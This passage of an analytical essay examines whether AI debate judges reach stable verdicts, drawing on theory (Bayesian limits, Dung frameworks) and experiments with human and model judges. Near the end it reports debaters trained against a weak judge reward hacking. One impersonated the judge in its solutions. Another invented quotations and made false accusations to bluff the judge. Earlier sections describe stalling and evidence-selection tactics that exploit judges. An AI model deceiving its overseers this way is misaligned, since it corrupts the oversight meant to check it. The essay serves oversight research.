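Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers who made 593,218 probability estimates about 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The volunteers' estimates moved 20% more than the fall in their uncertainty justified. Some people consistently moved too much. Among those who made an above-average number of estimates, excess movement in one half of the year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the other. Betting prices during sports matches moved only 4.6% too much, and the excess fell to about 1% once the researchers removed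 very small trades. A baseball algorithm's predictions moved about 7% too little.

If human judges in debates behaved like these forecasters, their squared changes would average at most about 0.3, so repeated large reversals would be rare. But the forecasters were following world events, and nobody was choosing what to show them in order to win.

A judge that never changes its credence always passes the test, because its movement and its fall in uncertainty are both zero. Noise in a judge's reports, however, inflates measured movement. In one of Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, 95% of reports made at a true belief of one half fell within a band 0.2 wide, and measured movement was about 8% too high. An AI judge that gives different credences when researchers ask it the same question twice will therefore appear to change its mind more than it does.

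### When the judge has the wrong prior

All these limits apply to averages over the cases the judge expects, in the proportions it expects. A small error in the prior does limited harm. If the judge gives every possible course of the debate at least half its real probability, the average movement can at most double. This doesn't apply to the stairwell judge who thinks switches are usually down when they are usually up, because it gives the most common stairwell a tiny fraction of its real probability.

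The convergence theorem still holds when the judge makes larger errors, and fails only if the judge gave zero probability to what actually happens. But Kovařík and Carey's stalling tactic exploits this weakness. One problem and its fix take the judge's credence from 0.8 to 0 and back, which adds 1.28 to the sum of squared changes. That is more than five times what a whole debate should add on average. A debater with a large enough supply of such problems could keep this up indefinitely.

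Excess movement doesn't reveal every wrong prior. In another simulation, Augenblick and Rabin's agents started at 0.6 instead of the correct 0.5, but weighed all later evidence correctly. With 100 sequences of beliefs, the test detected the error 6% of the time, close to its false-alarm rate of about 5%. A simpler check, for whether beliefs drift in one direction on average, detected it 52% of the time. The stairwell judge's error is much easier to find because it distorts every update.

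### When opponents choose the evidence

A judge can have an accurate prior about the world and still be wrong about why it is hearing a particular fact. Suppose a city has asked 10,000 residents whether a new bus route saves them time. The judge knows that 60% answered yes if the route works (answer A) and 40% if it does not (answer B). Its credence in A is 0.45. Alice reads out yes replies, and Bob reads out no replies.

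If the judge treats each reply as a random draw, a yes multiplies the odds on A by 1.5 and a no divides them by 1.5. The credence alternates between 0.55 and 0.45, so the verdict flips after every statement. After 25 statements, the squared changes add up to more than 0.25, and the debaters have thousands of replies left. Random draws would have led the same judge to the correct answer, because about six in ten would have supported it. Here the selection of replies causes all the flipping, since the replies, unlike the switches, don't change one another's meaning.

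A judge who understood how the debaters choose what to present would stay at 0.45 throughout because, like the politician listening to the two economists, the judge would learn nothing from their cases. The verdict on the bus route would be stable, but no better informed than before the debate.

Researchers can look for this mistake by averaging the change in credence separately for each speaker. A calibrated judge expects Alice to make a good case, so an ordinary good point from her should barely change its credence, and a poor one should count against her. Over many debates, its credence in A should not rise on average after she speaks. If its credence in A rises on average after Alice speaks and falls on average after Bob speaks, the judge is probably treating the points each side selects as a fair sample. It may also be giving too much weight to the latest argument, and researchers can't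 distinguish the two faults from the averages alone.

If the judge allows for the fact that debaters choose what to reveal, the limit holds again on average, though some debates may become more erratic. When the stairwell judge did this and all four switches were up, the squared changes added up to 2.70. The average total over all stairwells is still 0.21, provided that the debaters choose in the way the judge expects.

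### When an argument adds no new facts

In a dispute about a proof or a computer program, the judge may have all the relevant facts from the start, and the debaters only point out what follows from them. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) contrasts two reasons an observer may be unsure what a known program will output. The output may depend on a coin toss that the observer did not see, or on whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, which the observer has not worked out. Thinking for longer can resolve only the doubt about π.

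Standard probability theory does not allow doubt about the digit. If one claim implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. In logic, a true claim about π follows from any statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, so an ideal Bayesian would already be certain of it, and reasoning alone could never change its mind. Real judges can't work out every consequence of what they know, so reasoning often does change their minds, and the limit of 0.25 does not apply to these changes.

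One possible fix is to treat each new proof as evidence and update on it by Bayes' rule. An online post, *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, shows that this can fail when an opponent chooses the order of the proofs. For any computable set of probabilities that updates in a certain natural way, some order of valid proofs prevents the probabilities from converging. For many claims, the opponent can at any time push the probability as high or low as it likes. A follow-up, *You can't beat a troll by predicting it*, suggests that this is fairly easy.

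A later post, *An Untrollable Mathematician*, gives a prior whose probabilities approach a consistent limit as long as the judge eventually hears every logical truth. But a reader's comment on *An Untrollable Mathematician Illustrated* identified a weaker version of the problem. The prior divides a total weight of 1 among infinitely many sentences, so only finitely many can have more than any given small weight. An opponent can still swing the probability of each of the others across almost the whole range from 0 to 1.

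Garrabrant and colleagues approach the problem through betting. Their algorithm gives a probability to every sentence in a formal language and revises it daily, while a slower process proves theorems. Each probability is the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the sentence is true. The algorithm is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money.

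Under this condition, every price converges. If a sentence's price kept dropping below 0.4 and rising above 0.6 forever, a trader could buy one ticket at each low and sell it at the next high, as in Doob's proof, and the profits would grow without limit. The price converges to 1 for every provable sentence and to 0 for every disprovable one, whatever order the theorems arrive in.

The guarantee is still much weaker than a calibrated Bayesian's, because it has no equivalent of the 0.25 limit on movement. A price could swing between 0.4 and 0.6 a million times before it settled, since a million small profits still make a finite sum. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", partly because it uses computing resources inefficiently.

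They also prove that no general method can calculate when a price will settle. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any margin, and name a day after which the price would stay within that margin of 1 if the sentence was provable. Anyone could then determine whether a sentence was provable by running two searches at once, one for a proof and the other for a price that was still outside some margin after the named day. If the sentence is provable, the first search will find the proof. If it isn't, the price approaches a limit below 1, so the second search will eventually find such a price. But no program can decide provability for every sentence in a theory rich enough to describe computer programs, so no program can name these days. A judge who still doubts a theorem after a thousand arguments therefore has no general way to work out whether a valid proof would have convinced it by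 then.

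## Which bodies of argument lead to a stable answer

No general method can predict when a judge's doubts will end, but for some questions, the way the arguments relate to one another guarantees that the verdict will settle. In the simplest case, the arguments have no effect on one another.

### Evidence that adds up

Kovařík and Carey analyse a version of feature debate in which the features are pieces of evidence about one hidden fact. The pieces are independent in the sense that, for anyone who already knew the fact, learning one would not change how likely the others were. Kovařík and Carey think this is often a reasonable approximation when someone weighs the pros and cons of a car, and an especially good one for different people's replies to a questionnaire.

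Bayes' rule becomes simple addition if the judge works in log-odds. The log-odds of a credence b are log(b / (1 − b)), so a credence of one half has log-odds of 0, positive numbers favour A and negative numbers favour B. Each piece of evidence has a value

ev = log(probability of this evidence if A is true / probability of this evidence if B is true),

and the judge's log-odds at any point are the starting log-odds plus the values of everything revealed so far. A piece of evidence moves this total by the same amount whenever the judge hears it.

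Each feature therefore favours A, favours B or is irrelevant. Alice, who argues for A, uses only features that favour A, and Bob uses only those that favour B, until they run out and can turn to irrelevant facts. With N statements each, both do best by using their N strongest features. The final total is the same whoever speaks first, so the last-mover advantage disappears. Perfect debaters would both start by giving the credence that this total represents.

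Suppose the judge starts at even odds. Alice's pieces of evidence have strengths of 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.25, and Bob's have strengths of 1.5, 1.2, 0.9 and 0.6. Both present their strongest evidence first.

| Statement | Strength | Running total | Credence in A | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Alice | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.88 | A |
| 2, Bob | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 | A |
| 3, Alice | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.82 | A |
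| 4, Bob | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.57 | A |
| 5, Alice | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.69 | A |
| 6, Bob | 0.9 | −0.1 | 0.48 | B |
| 7, Alice | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.54 | A |
| 8, Bob | 0.6 | −0.45 | 0.39 | B |

The verdict stays with A for five statements and then flips on each of the next three. If Bob speaks first, it flips four times in the first five statements and then stays with B. The totals after each round are 0.5, 0.3, −0.1 and −0.45 in both orders. A researcher who recorded the verdict only after each round would therefore see one flip, in the third round, whichever debater went first.

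When pieces of evidence are independent, speaking order does not affect the verdict, but late arguments can still reverse it. Alice has the best single piece of evidence, while Bob has more good evidence in reserve, so a limit of one or two rounds favours her and three or four favours him.

### Knowing when the result is fixed

If both sides reveal their strongest evidence first, nothing a debater has left can be stronger than what that debater has just used. Suppose n of the N rounds are over and the trailing side's last piece of evidence had strength s. That side has N − n statements left, so it can add at most

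(N − n) × s.

The debate can stop once the remaining rounds cannot move the judge past the midpoint between the two debaters' answers, because the winner can no longer change. When one debater answers "certainly A" and the other "certainly B", the midpoint is a credence of one half, or total log-odds of 0.

| Rounds completed | Total | Trailing side | Most that side could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Bob | 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 |
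| 2 | 0.3 | Bob | 2 × 1.2 = 2.4 |
| 3 | −0.1 | Alice | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 |

The trailing side could always catch up, so this debate has to run to the end. Stopping after two rounds would have given the win to Alice, who goes on to lose. Stopping after three would have given it to the eventual winner, but the judge could not have known this, because Alice might have had another piece of strength 0.5 and Bob might have had nothing. The bound is more useful when one side is clearly weaker. If Bob's strengths had been 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, Alice would have led by 1.6 after one round and Bob could have added at most 1.2, so the debate could have ended after two statements instead of eight.

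Kovařík and Carey assume that debaters present their strongest evidence first. Without early stopping, debaters have no reason to do this, because the order doesn't affect the total. Early stopping gives them a reason, because if Bob opened with a weak point and saved a strong one, the bound would underestimate his remaining evidence, and the debate could end before he used the strong one.

The bound applies only to a debate with a fixed limit. Without a limit, the trailing side might have so many weak points that they would eventually outweigh everything else. Kovařík and Carey give a second bound for questions that depend on at most K features. The log-odds justified by all the evidence can differ from the final total by at most (K − 2N) times the larger of the two debaters' last strengths. If the example has ten relevant features, two remain after the eighth statement, so the log-odds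 from the full evidence could be up to 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 away from −0.45. Two more pieces of evidence for Alice, each only as strong as her last one, would bring the total to 0.05 and reverse the verdict.

The bus route survey shows how far a debate's verdict can be from what the full evidence supports. Suppose the route does save time, and about 6,000 residents answered "yes" and 4,000 answered "no". Each "no" cancels a "yes", so anyone who checks the verdict only after each complete round sees the same wrong answer 4,000 times. Bob then runs out of "no" answers, and Alice's next "yes" moves the verdict to the right answer, where it stays.

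### Endless evidence on both sides

Kovařík and Carey also assume that the total evidence is infinite for at most one side. The right answer in their model is the credence that all the evidence together would justify, so the sum of that evidence must be defined. If both sides have finite totals, the sum is finite, and the verdict settles unless the sum is exactly 0. If only Alice's total is infinite, her evidence will eventually outweigh all of Bob's. But if both totals are infinite, the sum is infinity minus infinity, which has no value until someone specifies the order in which to add the evidence.

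The same thing happens with a conditionally convergent series, an infinite sum that approaches a limit even though its positive terms alone add up to infinity and its negative terms alone add up to minus infinity. Bernhard Riemann proved that rearranging the terms can make the series approach any number, or have no limit.

For example, suppose Alice and Bob each have evidence of strengths 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. If they take turns, the total returns to 0 after every round. If Alice makes two statements for each one of Bob's, the total approaches log 2, which is a credence of 2/3. In general, if she makes p statements for every q of his, the total approaches log(p/q), and the judge's credence in A approaches p / (p + q), which is Alice's share of the statements.

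Debate rules usually give both sides the same number of statements, but the verdict can still flip forever if the two sides keep alternating in which has the stronger run of evidence.

The assumption also excludes some ordinary questions. A survey with infinitely many respondents, 60% of whom said yes, would contain infinite evidence for both sides. If Bob could make two statements for each of Alice's, the judge would become ever more certain of the wrong answer. Real surveys are finite, but a debater with 4,000 unfavourable replies to cite would not run out of them in a ten-round debate.

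### Arguments of shrinking importance

A verdict is easier to predict if the judge knows in advance how much each feature can matter. Kovařík and Carey study this case by writing each feature as a binary number and letting each statement reveal the next digit of one feature. The first digit shows whether the value is in the upper or lower half of its range, the second shows which half of that half, and so on.

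Suppose a council wants to estimate the cost of a new library. The price of the land could change the estimate a great deal, the choice of materials about half as much, and the furniture half as much again. Kovařík and Carey express such a pattern with a Lipschitz condition, which limits how fast a function can change. For any two possible worlds w and w′, the answers must satisfy

|f(w) − f(w′)| ≤ L × (½|w₁ − w₁′| + ¼|w₂ − w₂′| + ⅛|w₃ − w₃′| + …).

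Changing the first feature can therefore change the answer by at most L/2, changing the second by at most L/4, and so on. The answers in any two worlds differ by at most L.

Their Proposition 13 states that under this condition, a debate with N statements per side leads perfect debaters to answers within

L / 2^⌊√N⌋

of the truth, where ⌊√N⌋ is the square root of N rounded down. With 16 statements per side, the error would be at most L/16, or about 0.06L. With 100, it would be at most L/1,024, or about 0.001L.

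The proof describes a plan that either debater can follow without the other's help. The debater reveals a digit of feature 1, then of features 1 and 2, then of features 1, 2 and 3, and continues in this way. After n such passes, the debater has revealed n digits of feature 1, n − 1 of feature 2 and so on down to one digit of feature n. Each of these features can still change the answer by at most L/2ⁿ⁺¹, and all the untouched features together by at most L/2ⁿ. The remaining uncertainty is then at most

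L × (n + 2) / 2ⁿ⁺¹.

The published proof makes an algebraic mistake in its final step, when converting this into the proposition's formula. Sixteen statements allow five complete passes, so the valid part of the proof guarantees an error of at most 7L/64, about 0.11L rather than 0.06L. One hundred statements allow 13 passes and an error of at most 0.0009L, slightly below the proposition's figure. The mistake therefore affects the figures for shorter debates but not the main result that the error shrinks quickly. Kovařík and Carey put little weight on the exact formula and more on the fact that known limits on each feature's importance imply a limit on the error.

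Unlike independent evidence, this structure gives the judge a stable and nearly correct estimate after a number of statements that the judge can calculate in advance. Once one debater has narrowed the possibilities, every remaining one has an answer close to the true one, so nothing the opponent reveals later can move the estimate far.

A verdict based on the estimate can take longer to settle than the estimate itself. If the council only wants to know whether the library will exceed its budget, an estimate 20% over budget with a possible error of 5% is enough to answer the question. If the estimate is 1% over budget with the same possible error, the verdict could still flip several times as the last details come out.

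The Lipschitz condition also helps little if L is large. In the parity question with four switches, moving the fourth switch changes the answer from 0 to 1 although its weight is only 1/16, so L must be at least 16. With 16 statements per side, the error bound in Proposition 13 is then 1, so it rules out no answer, even though four statements per side would be enough to reveal every switch.

### Chains of rebuttals

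In both of these structures, each statement adds information about the world. Many statements in a debate instead try to show that an earlier one fails. *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) presents the best-known theory of such exchanges. Dung wanted to give a scientific account of the old saying that "the one who has the last word laughs best".

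Dung's argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which, without any information about what they claim. A set of arguments defends an argument A if, for every attacker of A, some member of the set attacks that attacker. The grounded extension is the smallest set that contains exactly the arguments it defends, and it represents what a cautious judge would accept. In a finite framework, a judge can find it by starting with every argument that has no attackers, then repeatedly adding every argument that the current set defends until there is nothing left to add.

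In Dung's opening example, two people whose countries are at war argue about who is blocking negotiations. The first blames the second's government because it does not recognise his. The second replies that his government does not recognise hers either. These two arguments attack each other, so if the exchange stops here, the grounded extension is empty and neither side has made its case. The first speaker then tries to justify not recognising the other government by calling it a terrorist government. Nothing attacks this third argument, so it enters the grounded extension whether or not the accusation is true, and it defends the first argument, which enters as well.

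Arguments can also form a chain in which A0 supports Alice's answer, A1 attacks A0, A2 attacks A1, and so on.

| Arguments so far | Grounded extension | Does the judge accept A0? |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | A0 | Yes |
| A0, A1 | A1 | No |
| A0 to A2 | A0, A2 | Yes |
| A0 to A3 | A1, A3 | No |
| A0 to A4 | A0, A2, A4 | Yes |

The judge always accepts the newest argument, because nothing attacks it yet, and then every second argument back along the chain. A0 therefore survives exactly when the number of later arguments is even, so the last speaker always wins. This is the same parity pattern as before, but here it arises without an unusual prior.

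If the chain of arguments has an end that both debaters know, the alternating verdicts do little harm in a debate long enough to reach it. Dung proved that a framework with no infinite chain of attacks has exactly one set of arguments that meets his various standards of acceptability. When such a framework is also finite, A0 belongs to this set if Alice can answer every line of attack until Bob has nothing left to say. The alternating quantifiers in Irving and colleagues' proposal express the same condition, that there is a reply to every objection.

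### Cycles and chains without end

Some frameworks have no such clear answer. Dung uses a well-known puzzle about Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. His being a Quaker suggests he was a pacifist, while his being a Republican suggests he was not. Each argument attacks the other. A judge could consistently accept either one, but the grounded extension is empty because neither has an independent defence.

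When three arguments attack each other in a cycle, the judge has no consistent way to choose which to accept. Suppose A attacks B, B attacks C and C attacks A. If the judge accepts A, then B fails, so C stands and defeats A. If the judge starts by rejecting A, the same reasoning leads to accepting it. This happens in any cycle with an odd number of arguments, the simplest being a single argument that attacks itself.

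Dung illustrates this with a love triangle. Three people want to pair off, and the first prefers the second, the second prefers the third and the third prefers the first. No arrangement is stable, because whichever two form a couple, one of them would rather be with the person left out, who would agree to the change. Dung concludes that a description with no stable solution may still be correct, because the situation itself may not have one. A debate's verdict may therefore keep reversing even when the debaters are good and the judge isn't confused. If each possible couple is treated as an argument, a judge who computes the grounded extension would accept none of the three, while one who simply sides with the latest attack could keep changing the verdict forever.

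An infinite chain has a similar effect. Every argument in it has an attacker, so the cautious judge has no unattacked argument to start from and the grounded extension is empty. Two consistent positions remain. Alice can indefinitely defend the one containing all the even-numbered arguments, and Bob can do the same for the one containing all the odd-numbered arguments.

Even if every chain is short, the verdict may never settle. Suppose Bob has an endless supply of separate objections to A0, and Alice has a conclusive reply to each. No chain has more than three arguments, so Dung's theorem applies and A0 is acceptable. But Bob's next objection can always reverse the verdict until Alice answers it.

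The verdict is certain to settle if no chain is infinite, each argument has only finitely many attackers, and debaters may not repeat themselves. By König's lemma, the first two conditions imply that only finitely many arguments bear on A0, so the debaters eventually run out of new ones.

### What argumentation frameworks leave out

Kovařík and Carey considered Dung's line of work less relevant to AI debate because it focuses on reasoning in which people can retract claims, and because it takes the arguments and their structure as given. Kovařík and Carey wanted to connect arguments to an underlying world instead.

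The first reason is weak when the concern is non-convergence. When a judge flips, they retract a conclusion after hearing something new. This happens in feature debate too, even though the facts the debaters have revealed remain true. Retraction is a reason to study Dung's frameworks here, since they show which patterns of attack make a judge keep changing sides.

The second, much stronger reason is that a framework contains no facts against which to check the accepted arguments, so it can help explain whether a verdict is stable but not whether it is correct. The framework also leaves out the hardest part of the judge's job, which is deciding whether one statement defeats another. If the judge wrongly believes that A3 refutes A2, the verdict will be wrong even though the rest of the calculation is correct.

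Attacks in Dung's original theory are also all-or-nothing, which keeps the swings in a chain from shrinking. Later researchers added weights and probabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that each rebuttal removes a fraction r of the strength of the argument it attacks, in proportion to the rebuttal's own strength. With r = 0.5, the strength of A0 goes from 1 to 0.5, 0.75, 0.625 and 0.6875 as rebuttals are added, and approaches 2/3. If the judge accepts A0 whenever its strength is at least one half, the verdict never flips. With r = 0.9, the verdict flips after each of the first 28 rebuttals, and the judge accepts A0 from then on. The reversals continue for as long as the debaters add rebuttals only if r = 1.

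### Matching questions to structures

Kovařík and Carey left open which real debates have independent evidence or satisfy a Lipschitz condition, though some cases seem fairly clear. Choosing between two cars is mostly a matter of adding up advantages and disadvantages. In cost estimates and questions about sample size, later arguments matter less and less, because people often know roughly how much each further item could change the result. Legal disputes often look more like chains, in which a rule has an exception and the exception has its own exception. In many other debates, nobody knows beforehand when new arguments will start to matter less.

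The debaters can also change the structure. In the bus debate, Bob could stop reading out no replies and claim that the city had questioned only people waiting at the new stops. If true, this claim undermines thousands of yes replies at once. The replies are no longer independent, and the debate becomes a chain of rebuttals about how the city chose its respondents. A debater who is losing on the weight of the evidence has an incentive to look for such an attack.

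Verdicts on complicated answers are especially likely to keep reversing. *Briefly thinking through some analogs of debate* (Tyre, 2022) argues that true answers sometimes need longer explanations than false ones, and that a longer explanation gives an opponent more to attack. Tyre's example is the minimum wage, where he considers the simple case in favor appealing but mistaken, and thinks showing why could take a slim textbook on supply and demand. One reader replied that long arguments deserve more suspicion because each extra step is another chance to be wrong. That is a sensible general rule, but it does not help an honest debater whose correct answer needs 20 steps. If every step attracts one objection and one successful reply, the verdict could flip 40 times before the judge accepts a sound explanation. If economists instead debated the minimum wage by comparing the results of separate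 studies, their evidence would mostly accumulate.

The creators of feature debate expected most realistic debates to be more stable than their worst cases, in which any new argument can overturn everything before it. They made an exception for some important moral questions, which they said really do flip back and forth, and they thought AI debate might be a bad idea for those. Suppose a doctor has promised to keep a patient's secret, which turns out to be a plan to hurt someone. This seems to justify breaking the promise. But the patient made the plan years ago and has since abandoned it. Then it emerges that the intended victim still lives in fear and has asked the doctor for help. Each fact can reasonably reverse the judgement, and how much the last one mattered is a poor guide to how much the next one will.

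## What happens to real judges as rounds are added

Researchers usually score a debate by whether the judge is right at the end. If they add rounds and average accuracy stays the same, the extra rounds may seem to have made no difference. But the average can stay level while many individual verdicts change. When there are two possible answers, every flip either corrects a wrong verdict or undoes a right one, so

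change in accuracy = share of verdicts going from wrong to right − share going from right to wrong.

If judges are right in 60 of 100 debates after the second round and in 60 after the third, between 0 and 80 verdicts may have flipped. The maximum occurs when all 40 wrong verdicts become right and 40 of the right ones become wrong. In general, if accuracy is a before a round and a′ after it, the share of verdicts that flipped is at least |a′ − a| and at most the smaller of a + a′ and 2 − a − a′.

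Real results can hide flips in this way. In one of the 2026 experiments by Carro and colleagues, 80 people each questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one answer, a set-up known as consultancy. Accuracy fell from 51.25% to 48.75%, a net loss of two right answers. But 34 people changed their verdict, 18 from right to wrong and 16 from wrong to right. To count flips, researchers have to track each judge's verdict through each debate, and most studies of debate do not.

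### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

Much of the early work used QuALITY, a set of difficult questions about long texts. The debaters can read the text, often a science-fiction story, while the judge sees only their arguments and the passages they quote. In the first attempts, in 2022, people debated for one or two turns. According to Kenton and colleagues, neither length significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

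A year later, the researchers behind *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* let the judge decide when to stop. Their 19 participants, most of them experienced competitive debaters, took turns debating and judging. The two debaters wrote their opening statements at the same time and then alternated. In each round, the judge could question them and had to report a credence, which the debaters could see. The judge then either ended the debate or accepted a small penalty for another round. The judge's score was

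log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the final credence in the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stops at a credence of 0.5 scores −1 before penalties, and one who is certain and right scores 0. Another round is therefore cheap for a judge who is unsure. Once a calibrated judge's credence passes about 0.994, however, even learning the answer for certain would not make up for the penalty.

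The judges were right 84% of the time in debate and 74% in consultancy, and the debates were about a third shorter. In 33% of the mistakes, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing sides, so the debaters had no chance to answer the judge's final reasoning. That percentage combines the two cases, so it does not show how many mistakes came immediately after the judge changed sides. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate did no better than consultancy.

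In this design, the judge states a credence at every turn, so flips can be counted. But the record ends once the judge expects little more from the debate. The longest debates are those where judges stayed unsure, so frequent flips in late rounds could reflect harder questions rather than an effect of length.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* by fixing the number of rounds in advance. Their debaters were copies of GPT-4-Turbo. For each argument, the debater wrote 16 versions and submitted the one that a second copy rated most persuasive. In the main experiments, which had three rounds, the best AI judge was right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without a debate.

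In a separate test on 400 questions, debates ran for up to six rounds. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, became significantly less accurate after the second round, while GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy stayed about the same. The AI judges were most accurate after one or two rounds.

Khan and colleagues suggest that the weaker judge could not weigh up the exchange as it grew longer, and that the debater with the wrong answer became more persuasive over the rounds. However, they also found that the copy of GPT-4-Turbo that rated the arguments gave the wrong side's arguments a lower and lower probability of success in later rounds. Both results could hold if GPT-4-Turbo mostly raised its credence in verdicts that were already right, because accuracy changes only when a credence crosses one half. The results could also differ because comparing drafts of one argument is a different task from judging a whole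 transcript.

The six-round test reports accuracy at each debate length, but not how many verdicts changed from one length to the next. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy stayed level, which could mean that its verdicts were stable or that flips in opposite directions cancelled out. At 76% accuracy, up to 48% of verdicts could flip in every round without changing the overall figure.

The debaters may also have had little left to say. Khan and colleagues examined the human judges' mistakes and found that the debater with the right answer had often chosen quotes badly or repeated some from earlier rounds instead of offering new evidence. Still, of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 44% said more than three rounds would be useful, and none said they usually decided after the first round.

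### Who changes sides, and in which direction

Judges in the QuALITY debates start out knowing almost nothing about the story, but Carro and colleagues studied judges who already had an opinion. The researchers wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, on ten scientific and technological subjects such as supersonic aircraft and 3D-printed organs. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the statements for three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn. The judges were members of the public or AI models that score lower than the debaters on standard tests. Each judge chose a statement before and after the debate.

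| Judge | Judgments | Right before | Right after | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People judging alone | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 4.3% | 20.7% |
| People who would later discuss the debate with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 5.5% | 16.5% |
| People who would later discuss the debate with AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 13.3% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 190 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 8.9% | 2.6% |
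| Claude Sonnet 4, with an assigned belief | 396 | 52.3% | 50.8% | 7.8% | 6.3% |

All the figures are from before any discussion, so the three groups of people had done much the same thing, but only the first group's gain is statistically significant. Across the three groups, about a quarter of the people changed their verdict, and seven in ten of those changes were towards the right answer. The judges gave no verdict between rounds, so these figures are lower limits on the number of flips.

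Claude Sonnet 4 and the people who judged alone gave up right answers at about the same rate, 11%. Of the 38 people in that group who were right at first, four changed to the wrong answer. Claude was right at first in 162 judgments and changed 17 of them. Claude's figure in the table is about twice as high because it was right at first more often, and a judge can only give up a right answer that it started with.

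People and Claude differed mainly in how often they corrected wrong answers. Of the 54 people who started out wrong, 19 (35%) moved to the right answer, while Claude corrected only 5 of its 28 mistakes (18%). Claude also had fewer mistakes to correct. If it had started with as many as the people did, the same rates would have raised its accuracy by about 6 percentage points instead of lowering it. The comparison is rough because the numbers are small and Claude's mistakes may be unusually hard to correct.

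Accuracy could level off while verdicts kept flipping. If further debates kept changing people's minds at these rates, accuracy would settle at about 77%, but each new debate would still flip about 16% of verdicts, half from wrong to right and half from right to wrong. The rates would probably fall as the arguments became familiar, though only a longer experiment could show how quickly.

Other AI judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved significantly, from 84.8% to 90.4%. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash showed no significant change. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly worse than guessing.

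Because the larger models already knew most of the answers, Carro and colleagues also told them to hold a general belief about each subject, true in half the cases and false in the rest. A model might have to believe, for instance, that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. After a debate, GPT-5.2 tended to move further towards the belief it had been given. With true beliefs, 13.1% of its verdicts changed from wrong to right and none changed from right to wrong. With false beliefs, 14.1% changed from right to wrong and only 3.0% from wrong to right. About 15% of its verdicts changed overall, but its accuracy rose only from 51.5% to 52.5%.

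Claude Sonnet 4 showed a weaker version of the same pattern, while Gemini 2.5 Pro instead improved with false beliefs, from 3.5% to 20.2%. The judges had instructions both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons, so some of the differences may come from how each model interpreted them.

Carro and colleagues think debate helps most when it gives judges facts they lack, as in the story experiments, and less when it has to overturn a belief. They cite *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024), which found that debate offered little benefit over asking the judge directly when debaters and judge had the same information. This difference might also affect how quickly a verdict settles, because debaters eventually run out of new quotes from a story the judge hasn't read, but can keep disputing the meaning of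 familiar facts for as long as the rules allow.

### One, two or three statements during training

In the experiments so far, the debaters did not learn from the verdicts, but Kenton and colleagues trained theirs on problems similar to those in a difficult American mathematics competition. They compared three arrangements. In A, Alice's solution goes straight to the judge. In AB, Bob criticises the solution before the judge votes. In ABA, Alice also replies to Bob. A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model played both debaters, and the judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training.

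They tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Let TP be the number of right solutions that the judge accepts and FN the number it rejects. Let FP be the number of wrong solutions that it accepts and TN the number it rejects. Then

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

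Suppose 75 of Alice's 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 70 of those and 10 of the 25 wrong ones. The MCC is 0.58. After more training, Alice still gets 75 right but has become more persuasive, and the judge now accepts 74 right solutions and 22 wrong ones. The judge's acceptance rate has risen from 80% to 96%, but the MCC has fallen to 0.24. Kenton and colleagues treat a falling MCC as evidence of reward hacking, meaning the model is learning to exploit the judge's errors.

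When Alice had no critic, her reward rose while the judge's MCC and, later, her own accuracy fell. She learned to write comments in her solutions as though she were the judge or Bob, and about 90% of her solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's written assessments also shrank, from about 3,000 words to 500.

With Bob's critique added, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy no longer declined after its peak. That peak was only slightly higher, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without the critique. A model rewarded for correct answers, with no judge, reached 77.3%. These results come from three training runs without a critic, four with one, and one in which the model was rewarded for correct answers.

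In preliminary tests with this judge, Alice's reply made no further difference. Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. With the weakened judge, the MCC held up best under ABA, less well under AB and worst under A. Alice's accuracy followed the same order, and under ABA it almost matched her accuracy under AB with the stronger judge.

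The third statement therefore helped a judge who couldn't solve the problems alone. It also gave Alice the last word, which Bob had under AB, and the results do not show how much of the gain came from the additional argument and how much from the change in final speaker. A preference for whoever speaks last is unlikely to explain the whole gain, because it would make the judge accept more of Alice's wrong solutions as well as more of her right ones.

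The results also do not show how often Alice's reply flipped the verdict, because the judge votes only on finished transcripts and each arrangement trained its own debaters. Under AB, Bob learned to bluff the weakened judge by inventing quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claiming that she had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Under ABA, Alice responded with capital letters and accusations, but the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. The extra statement seems to have improved the verdicts even though the debaters behaved more crudely.

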